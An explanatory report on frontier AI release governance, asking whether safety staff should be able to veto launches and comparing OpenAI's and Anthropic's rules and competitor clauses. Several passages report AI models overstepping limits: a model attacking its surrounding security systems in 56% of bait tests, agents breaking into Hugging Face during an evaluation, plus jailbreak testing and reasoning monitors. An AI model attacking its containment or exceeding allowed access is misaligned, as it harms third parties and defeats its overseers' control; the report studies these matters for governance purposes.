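# Should safety staff at AI companies be able to veto a release when competitors' responses are uncertain?

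## How AI companies decide on a release, and where competitors come in

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Before one of these companies releases a new model to the public or to a limited group of outsiders, its safety staff test whether the model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems, and whether the protections around it hold. The safety staff usually advise on the release, while someone with wider responsibilities makes the decision.

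METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Only nine stated conditions under which the company would halt a release; those of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. The policies also change quickly. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and by July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

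### From the first tests to monitoring

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the steps in a release decision in enough detail to follow one at a time. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but does not seem to have published it by the start of December.

A release decision begins with an assessment of what the model could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research, and it defines two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and one at "Critical" opens an unprecedented route. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.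 Testers first run automated evaluations, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If they need more evidence, they run laboratory studies, call on outside evaluators, or bring in experts to attack the system. They test a variant of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals. They treat the result as a lower bound, because better tools may later get more out of the same model. The findings go into a Capabilities Report.

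If the model looks likely to cross a threshold, staff turn to safeguards. They list the ways the harm could happen, pick a safeguard for each, and decide how to measure its effectiveness and what score is good enough. The dangers include malicious users and misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. To guard against malicious users, a company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it and block abusers, or give access only to people it has vetted.

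OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, are an example of these measurements. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into helping), Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used bait to test whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when their assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, did so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI made all these measurements itself. About one test request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, leaving classifiers (programs that scan requests and answers for abuse) and account monitoring to catch the rest. Someone still has to judge whether these protections are good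 enough.

The staff then write a Safeguards Report covering the routes to harm, how well each safeguard works, the remaining risk, and the weak points in the evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI went further and argued for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats this as an aspiration and concedes that AI cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

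Internal review comes next. At OpenAI, both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of company leaders from several functions rather than the staff who ran the tests. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The chief executive or a delegate receives the recommendation and makes the decision. A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), oversees the process.

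Laws have begun to shape release decisions. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. Its bar for harm is far lower, and the risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and to write down why it finds the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

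Companies can release a model in stages. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026 and planned to extend it to all approved customers of the same programme over the following weeks. With Astra, it planned a broader release but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a few testers at first. Staged access matters to the argument about vetoes because a company that refuses to release a model to everyone may still be able to release it to some.

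The company continues to monitor a model after launch. For Astra, OpenAI set up classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorised. It warned users that these would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. On launch day it also published a summary of the risks, *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company required a safety review before employees could use a research model and another before outside customers could, so the release decision is now the last of several checks.

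### The participants and their interests

Safety staff know the test results best, and they are responsible if they miss a danger. But if they raise a false alarm, their colleagues lose a launch and they lose some credibility. They also depend for their jobs on the company whose plans they are holding up. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

Product leaders answer for revenue, customers and launch dates. The harm a delay does to them is immediate and visible, whereas nobody can point to an attack that the delay prevented. Overly strict safeguards also hurt them, since customers whose legitimate work keeps getting interrupted may go elsewhere. Their concerns are legitimate, because people who defend computer networks need capable models too.

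The chief executive has to weigh all of this, along with investors and the law. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. Moving fast also carries risks. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the company's culture put growth and rapid development before safety. A chief executive who overrules a warning now has to consider how the decision would look in court.

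Directors have less at stake in any one launch and more in the company's survival and purpose, but they see mostly what management shows them. Some companies also involve people further from the daily business. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from its board, has had the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. OpenAI has signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them deep access to its internal models and systems. These evaluators' reputations depend on finding problems, but they need OpenAI's goodwill to keep their access. None of these arrangements gives a role to the people a cyberattack would hurt.

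### Absolute and marginal risk

The absolute risk of an AI model is the harm to expect from it, whatever other companies do. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds to what other available models already make possible. For example, if thieves use bolt cutters from a hardware shop in ten burglaries a year, the absolute risk of selling the cutters is ten burglaries a year. If nine of those burglaries would have happened anyway with the same cutters from the shop across the road, the marginal risk is one.

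Both figures are true, but marginal risk measures only what changes if one shopkeeper stops selling while the other continues. If both shopkeepers reason this way, each keeps selling because the other does, and neither counts the nine burglaries as hers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the AI version as models that pose absolute risk but little marginal risk "because you should see the other guy". Anthropic's risk reports assess both overall and marginal risk, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

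A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the other tools it is compared with. In biology, OpenAI defines its High threshold by how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's launch in 2026 cannot change that baseline. If the baseline is whatever is on the market today, every launch by a competitor lowers the marginal risk of the next one. And once a company starts counting models that competitors have *not yet* released, it has to forecast the baseline.

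### What competitors might do

When a company releases a model or holds one back, other developers can respond in several ways. They may speed up because a release has taken their customers or a delay has left a gap in the market. Once a model is out, they may copy it by studying it and trying to distil it, which means training their own model on its answers. OpenAI reported a rise in attempted misuse, including distillation, when it launched GPT-6 Cyber. Other developers may also weaken their safeguards to launch sooner or to attract users annoyed by a competitor's refusals. They may hold back too, or they may do nothing because their schedule depends on chips and training runs rather than on other companies' announcements.

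A delay at one company may tempt a competitor to rush its own release, or may make it easier for the competitor to justify taking more time.

Forecasting is hard partly because companies keep the capabilities of their unreleased models secret. Even companies willing to disclose them lack a common measure. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. The Greek trade site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also reports that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

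Competitors' plans are also secret. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It has since said that such pauses set it back against competitors, and that it chose them without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any safety incidents. An outside observer cannot tell whether either company's delay influenced the other's. A competitor may also not have firm plans yet, since its own safety staff could find something next week that changes them.

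Competitors' responses are hard to predict mainly because they depend on what competitors expect you to do. If a competitor expects you to launch on Friday regardless of your test results, it has a reason to hurry. If it expects you to wait for a repair, it may repair its own safeguards, or it may see a chance to get ahead. So to predict its response, you have to estimate what it expects from you, and changing your own decision rule can change that response.

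Journalists often describe this competition as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios did in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. The label may fit, but using it assumes that we know what the companies want. A company that would gladly slow down *provided that the others do* is in a different game, called a stag hunt, in which trust can be enough to make waiting the best choice. Public remarks don't show which game the companies are in. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but a company in either game could say this without giving anything up. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, doubted that one company's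 temporary pause would be enough for humans to stay in charge, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

A company can look at a competitor's past launches, its published policy and the safeguards on its current model. These are usually enough to guess when the competitor will launch its next model, but much less useful for guessing how it would respond if the company delayed its own release.

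### Companies A and B

In a hypothetical case, company A has a new model ready that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The safety staff test the safeguard against cyber misuse and find that testers posing as attackers get working attack code out of the model more often than the company's standard allows. The staff think they can fix the safeguard, but not before the launch date. People at A also believe that company B, a competitor, is some weeks behind with a similar model and weaker safeguards. They infer this from B's last release and from talk in the industry.

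A's head of product argues for launching. She says that if A waits, B will launch first, attackers will get the same capability from a model with poorer protection, and A will have lost its customers without making anyone safer. The safety staff reply that B may be late or may find a fault in its own model, and that A will have made possible any attack carried out with its new model before B launches.

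They disagree about the baseline. B's model is not available yet, so on the strict definition almost all of the absolute risk from the new capability is also marginal risk today. The head of product's argument works only if B's future launch is counted as having already happened. Even if she is right about B, an early launch by A gives attackers some weeks with a tool they would otherwise lack. But if she is right that a delay would leave the market to B, that added risk may be worth accepting. A could also give the model only to vetted defenders for now, so they can fix flaws before B launches, but A would still give up most of its own launch.

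The safety staff can measure how often the safeguard fails, but the chief executive also has to consider how B will respond, which nobody at A can forecast. Should the safety staff be able to stop this release, rather than only advise against it, when so much of the outcome depends on B's response?

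## What counts as a veto and who holds one today

Suppose the safety staff at company A tell the chief executive that the safeguard isn't good enough. If they can only recommend, he has to hear them out but can still launch on Friday. If they hold a veto, A can't launch on Friday unless they agree or someone authorized to lift the veto does so.

A veto is the power to stop a release by refusing consent, when the person who wants to release cannot set that refusal aside. Most companies let somebody object, so the second condition matters more. One way to test it is to ask whether the chief executive, acting alone, could get around a refusal the same day by overruling it, launching without waiting for an answer, replacing the person who refused, or rewriting the rule. If so, the objector has something weaker than a veto.

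A veto can still be a veto if someone else can override it. If the company's board can override the safety staff by a vote, the chief executive still has to persuade the directors. But if the chief executive can override them alone by writing a memo explaining why, the staff have only the right to make a recommendation and to get a written explanation if it is rejected.

A veto is also only a power to block releases. The safety staff can't use it to launch anything or to pick A's next product, but they can bargain with it. For example, they might refuse a general release but agree to one for vetted defenders only.

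### Neighbouring powers

Under joint approval, two or more named people or bodies must all agree before a release. Each then has a veto, provided that none can remove another. If Company A's chief executive and head of safety must both sign, only the head of safety gains a veto, because the chief executive could already stop a release.

A reversal right is the power of a higher body, such as a board, to undo a decision. It differs from a veto in what happens when nobody acts. A release that needs consent waits until someone gives it, but a release that a board may reverse goes ahead unless the directors find out about it, meet and step in. Directors who are busy, or who don't want to embarrass the chief executive, let the release through without deciding to.

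People with no formal power to stop a launch can often delay it by asking for more tests. If a company can't launch without the testers' report, the testers can delay the launch by two weeks by saying they need that long to attack the safeguard. When a competitor is close behind, the dispute may be mostly about a delay of that length. But asking for tests is a poor substitute for a veto, because the delay ends when the tests do and because the request hides the disagreement. When staff say they need more data, the chief executive can't tell whether they do or whether they already think the release is unsafe.

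### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (actual control over the decision). Their model explains how someone without the right to decide can end up deciding.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects. Some of the projects would do serious damage, and at first neither person can tell which. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each person's probability rises with their effort. The boss has formal authority, so if he is informed, he picks the project he likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he accepts her proposal, because a blind choice would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability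 (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a chief executive can judge the evidence himself in 30% of cases, and the safety staff reach a clear finding in 80%, the staff in effect decide in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of cases.

The boss's expected benefit, before the cost of his effort, is *E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B*, where *E* is the probability that he identifies his favourite project himself, *e* is the probability that his subordinate identifies hers, *B* is the value to him of his favourite, and *α* is the probability that her favourite suits him as well. When their interests are far apart, *α* is low and he has more reason to investigate for himself. But the more he investigates, the less often her proposal decides the outcome, so she has less reason to work on it. Giving her formal authority would make her work harder, but he would lose control. This is one argument for a veto at AI companies, since testers who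 expect to be overruled have less reason to look hard for problems.

The model fits a release decision imperfectly. An uninformed boss in the model defers because he has no better basis for deciding. But a chief executive who hasn't followed the test results still knows roughly what the launch is worth to the company, and he may launch for that reason.

Competitors weaken the staff's real authority further. The staff at A know more than the chief executive about the safeguard, but no more than he does about company B. He can accept all their findings and still launch, arguing that B will do worse. So a company that relies on its leaders' habit of deferring to safety staff should expect that habit to be weakest when competitors matter most. A formal veto would still work, because its holder can use it without knowing more than anyone else. Critics can fairly object that the staff could then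 block a release on a question they understand no better than the chief executive does.

### Hard cases

If an officer must sign every release but the chief executive can replace that officer the same day, the arrangement is joint approval only on paper. The chief executive can set a refusal aside by appointing a more willing officer, so the arrangement fails the test for a veto. The required signature still has some value, because dismissing somebody during a safety dispute is conspicuous. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order that evening. The refusals made the dismissal much more politically damaging, and the outcry was so great that the administration named a new prosecutor within two weeks.

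A group whose advice the leadership has never rejected is harder to classify. It may have so much authority that nobody dares to contradict it, or it may have learned to recommend only what the leadership will accept. To tell which, an outsider would need to know of cases in which the leadership badly wanted to launch, the group said no, and the launch didn't happen. Even a group that has stopped several launches this way has no veto, because the leadership could still reject its advice.

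A board may have the power to reverse a release only after it has happened. If the company runs the model on its own computers, the board can order it to cut off access, which prevents further misuse but doesn't undo any attacks already carried out. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may already have a copy, and the board can reverse very little. A staged release makes this power more useful because the board can step in while only a few vetted customers have the model. Without such a stage, the board can only limit damage, and it would be misleading to call that a veto.

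### OpenAI

OpenAI (2023) set up the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and a dedicated Preparedness team in the first version of its framework. The group's current rules, in Appendix B of the April 2025 version, give OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) the final say on both the launch and any remaining risk. SAG members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew. The leadership also picks the chair, who has the last word within the group. The SAG cannot "filibuster" a decision, because the leadership can decide without its participation.

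The SAG therefore has no veto, but it does have some authority. It makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It can ask for more tests and bring in independent experts. Rejecting its advice can draw scrutiny inside the company, because employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except where the material is highly sensitive. However, members know who will decide on their reappointment, and OpenAI wants their recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

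OpenAI's testers may have more power to delay a release than the SAG, the group above them. Under the framework, every covered model goes through the automated evaluations before release. OpenAI lets its leadership proceed without the SAG but makes no similar exception for the tests.

OpenAI also commits not to release a model at the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. This commitment doesn't depend on anyone refusing a release, but the leadership makes the final judgment on whether the safeguards are sufficient. An employee who thinks the leadership is wrong can file a complaint. OpenAI promises to investigate it, but doesn't promise to hold the launch in the meantime.

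The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 leaves this division of power unchanged. It refers readers back to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI governs releases. It adds that the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for European purposes, but does not specify whether they could block a European release. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

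OpenAI's directors have more power than its safety staff. Under Appendix B, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI sets no waiting period between the decision and the launch, so the board may be able to act only after the launch. The SSC gained a stronger power in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Under the terms agreed then, the committee can require protective measures, up to halting a release. This is the closest thing OpenAI has to a veto, and directors hold it. But the committee has to step in to use it, so a launch it doesn't examine closely can go ahead without its consent.

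The new Preparedness Framework that OpenAI was working on in August could change all this. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety case practices, and its *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among the posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. Astra reached that threshold in September, but the published rules for deciding on a release are still those of April 2025.

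In an 18 November blog post describing its safety reviews, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Under Appendix B, the SAG reviews every covered release. The "may" could be loose drafting, or it could hint that the SAG's review is becoming optional under the new rules.

Who is left to do the reviewing is also disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, nothing in the April 2025 framework would have prevented the leadership from disbanding the team. Because the leadership controls the resources for carrying out the framework, a chief executive could break up the team that does the tests and might never need to overrule it.

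The four outside evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November don't appear to have a veto. ITPro describes rights of access and plans to publish, but no right to stop a release. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's rules come closer to a veto. Version 3.4 of its policy, apparently the newest, took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, the company's experts draft a Risk Report covering its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the reasoning. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any release or development plans that depend on it. The RSO's duties also include approving relevant release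 decisions, reviewing major contracts and interpreting the policy.

Anthropic doesn't state what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. The RSO has a veto if a release needs approval from both, but is only an adviser if the chief executive has the casting vote. They might also take the dispute to the board. The wording favours a veto, since a duty to approve releases would be odd if withholding approval had no effect. But because the rule isn't explicit, it would be easy to reinterpret during a dispute, especially with a launch date approaching.

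The policy also doesn't cover who appoints the RSO or who can remove one. If the chief executive can replace the RSO alone, the RSO is in the same position as the officer in the first hard case, whose signature is required but whom the chief executive can replace the same day. Anthropic's safeguards around the position mostly protect other people from the RSO. For example, staff can report violations to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO goes to at least one board member. Anthropic also promises to protect anyone who reports a violation from retaliation. That might help an RSO who reported the chief executive for breaking the policy, but it wouldn't obviously help one who merely disagreed with the chief executive about a risk.

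Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but its policy doesn't expressly apply the joint procedure to that analysis. The RSO's power over that launch then depends on the general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, a term Anthropic doesn't define. The RSO also interprets the policy, so a determined one could read the word broadly.

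The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) normally learn of a decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. They must approve the report only when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Outside reviewers, where Anthropic uses them, have 30 days to comment publicly, so their comments can arrive too late to affect the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have the full review finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report, and may later make this a requirement.

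The RSO's position is better protected than the SAG's against a change in the rules. The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT, so the chief executive can't abolish the RSO's role in approvals alone. At OpenAI, the SAG advises on proposed amendments to the Preparedness Framework and the leadership decides, as it does on releases.

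| | OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | Anthropic (policy 3.4, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The SAG, using reports on capabilities and safeguards | Internal experts and reviewers; sometimes outside reviewers |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the RSO together; no rule for a disagreement |
| Who can stop or reverse a release | The board can reverse; the SSC can halt, under the 2025 terms with the attorneys general | No reversal right in the policy; the board and LTBT must approve some reports |
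| Who appoints and removes | The leadership appoints the SAG and its chair; no rule on early removal | Not stated for the RSO |
| Who can change the rules | The leadership, after advice from the SAG | The board, in consultation with the LTBT |

Under OpenAI's rules, the SAG could find Company A's cyber safeguard insufficient and recommend fixing it first, but the chief executive could still launch on Friday. The staff's best hope would be for the SSC to hear about the dispute by Thursday and stop the launch. Under Anthropic's rules, an RSO who agreed with the staff could refuse approval. The chief executive would then have to change the RSO's mind, claim a casting vote that the policy doesn't mention, or replace the RSO.

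The people who run the tests don't hold a veto at either company. At Anthropic, the RSO would have to use one on their behalf. The RSO is "a designated member of staff", and Anthropic doesn't require that person to come from the safety teams or to have no other job. An RSO who also ran a large part of the business would have divided interests, even with a secure veto.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

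The frameworks the other large developers published in 2025 were less specific about who could stop a release. Some of these rules may have changed since.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 came nearest to requiring consent. When a model reached an alert threshold, company bodies such as its AGI Safety Council were to review and approve the plan for dealing with the risk. A council that must approve has more power than a group that only recommends, but how much more depends on who sits on it and whether a more senior executive can bypass it.

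Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from the same month, was closer to OpenAI's arrangement. Staff prepared a recommendation on deployment, and the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 assigned "risk owners" to areas such as cyberattacks, but making someone responsible for a risk doesn't give that person the right to hold up a launch.

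### How outsiders have graded these rules

Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues scored twelve companies' published frameworks in December 2025 (*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), using 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria are grouped under identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The governance criteria cover decision-making, including whether a company has named the people responsible for each risk and has a protocol for deciding whether to go ahead.

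The overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so an impossible standard doesn't explain most of the low scores. The results predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

Companies earn higher grades for clear procedures, but a clear procedure can leave all the power with one person. A company could score well on decision-making with a rule that the chief executive decides alone after reading a detailed report. Another could score badly because it never wrote down that its chief executive always defers to the head of safety. The study assessed documents, so it couldn't measure real authority. A high score is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the company could stop a launch.

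## How company policies take competitors into account

The safety policies of several AI companies contain competitor clauses, which change a company's requirements according to what other developers do. These clauses can change the grounds for a veto. A safeguard that is too weak under the rules this month may be acceptable next month if a competitor releases a less safe model.

A policy clause about competitors can depend on what a competitor has already released, what it will soon have, or how it would react to the company's decision. The company can check much of what has been released by using the competitor's model. It has to forecast what the competitor will soon have, but that forecast concerns a project already under way. The company can't observe the competitor's reaction before deciding, and even afterwards it can't see how the competitor would have acted if the decision had been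 different.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists two baselines for comparison besides competitors: the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. It explains that comparisons appeal to companies because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, which makes their absolute probability hard to estimate. It may still be possible to judge that one model is more dangerous than another.

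### OpenAI

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the case in which another frontier developer develops or releases a system at the High or Critical threshold without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the world would then already face more risk, and that its own safeguards could remove less of it. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

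- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI doesn't have to adjust anything, and a competitor's poorly safeguarded cyber model wouldn't justify relaxing OpenAI's protections against biological weapons. OpenAI also can't adjust on the basis of a forecast, because the event must already have occurred. A model that a competitor has built but not released could meet this condition, though OpenAI would probably need the competitor's cooperation, or a leak, to confirm the model's capabilities and safeguards.

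The conditions are looser than they appear. OpenAI doesn't define rigorous confirmation or a meaningful increase in risk, and the comparison with the other developer can set a very low minimum. For example, suppose OpenAI requires a safeguard to stop 95% of test attacks, and a competitor releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 60%. A safeguard that stops 65% would be more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI would then only have to meet the condition on overall risk, and it could argue that any attackers it turned away would go to the competitor. If every company had this clause, the others' safeguards could all end up only slightly better than the weakest company's.

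Competitors also affect ordinary reviews. When the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) judges whether safeguards suffice, it considers the model's capabilities, the harms they could lead to, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the baseline risk from other companies' models. To assess the baseline, it reviews other developers' released models that have crossed the thresholds, along with any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI doesn't specify how the baseline should affect the result, and it doesn't apply the three conditions here. A SAG member could argue that a weak safeguard is sufficient because attackers have an alternative, and OpenAI could then lower its standard in practice without invoking section 4.3. But OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal the argument.

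Competitors' releases have less effect on the capability thresholds, because OpenAI measures some capabilities against past baselines. It uses a 2021 baseline for biology and compares help with AI research to its researchers' productivity in 2024. It also tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause the same harm with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.

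Section 4.3 doesn't name anyone to make the adjustment. The leadership presumably makes it after hearing from the SAG, as it does with releases.

### Anthropic's policy before February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) mostly ignored competitors. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed a particular standard of safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard or find an equally good interim measure, it had to replace the model with a less capable one. If the problem was security against theft, it had to delete the model's weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harshest of these measures. GovAI traces the commitment to pause back to the first version of the policy, in 2023.

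A footnote made an exception for cases where another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, since it would be adding little to the risk. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

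This footnote gave Anthropic more freedom than OpenAI has, because Anthropic could act on a forecast, without meeting a set standard of proof or promising to stay more protective than the competitor. But the footnote was part of the rule on changing the policy, which required the board's approval in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so Anthropic would apparently have needed that approval to lower its safeguards.

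Competitors could also affect one of the tests in the main rule. To meet the stricter of its two deployment standards, Anthropic had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get information that made them much more able to cause a catastrophe than "other available tools" did. A competitor's release of a dangerous model would have improved those tools and made the test easier to pass.

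### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced these rules on 24 February 2026. Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

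In a blog post published the same day, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic gave more practical reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

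Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

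These reasons support different changes. Ambiguous tests are a reason to rely less on fixed thresholds, whatever competitors do. If no company can achieve a safeguard, a company might drop it or might not build the model that needs it. To justify a policy that lets it continue, Anthropic also needs the argument about who sets the pace, and that argument is only as strong as its assumption about what would change if one company paused.

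Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that companies developing such AI make a strong argument that the model would not make anyone, including users backed by the most powerful states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to do security research, monitor its development work, run tests and publish reports.

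Anthropic loosened only part of the policy. It promises to keep its existing protections, or equally robust ones, for models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Under the old footnote, Anthropic could have lowered those protections if competitors were careless, but the policy no longer includes that exception.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

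Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the table of commitments related to competitors from version 3.0. The table, in Appendix A, sets out three scenarios.

In the scenario "Anthropic in the lead", Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. In that case, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed until it has that argument. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

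The scenario "Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has developed, or will soon develop, a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.

The "General upleveling" scenario is one where a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at comparable or lower cost. If Anthropic has strong evidence of this, it will make a significant effort to do as well or better, but it won't necessarily delay anything. Costs can be hard to compare because the same safeguard might be much more expensive for a competitor with less spare computing power. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules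 after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

Both commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automated research was probably part of the reason. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a steady overall pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Neither commitment would therefore necessarily cover a model that was extremely dangerous in the hands of hackers.

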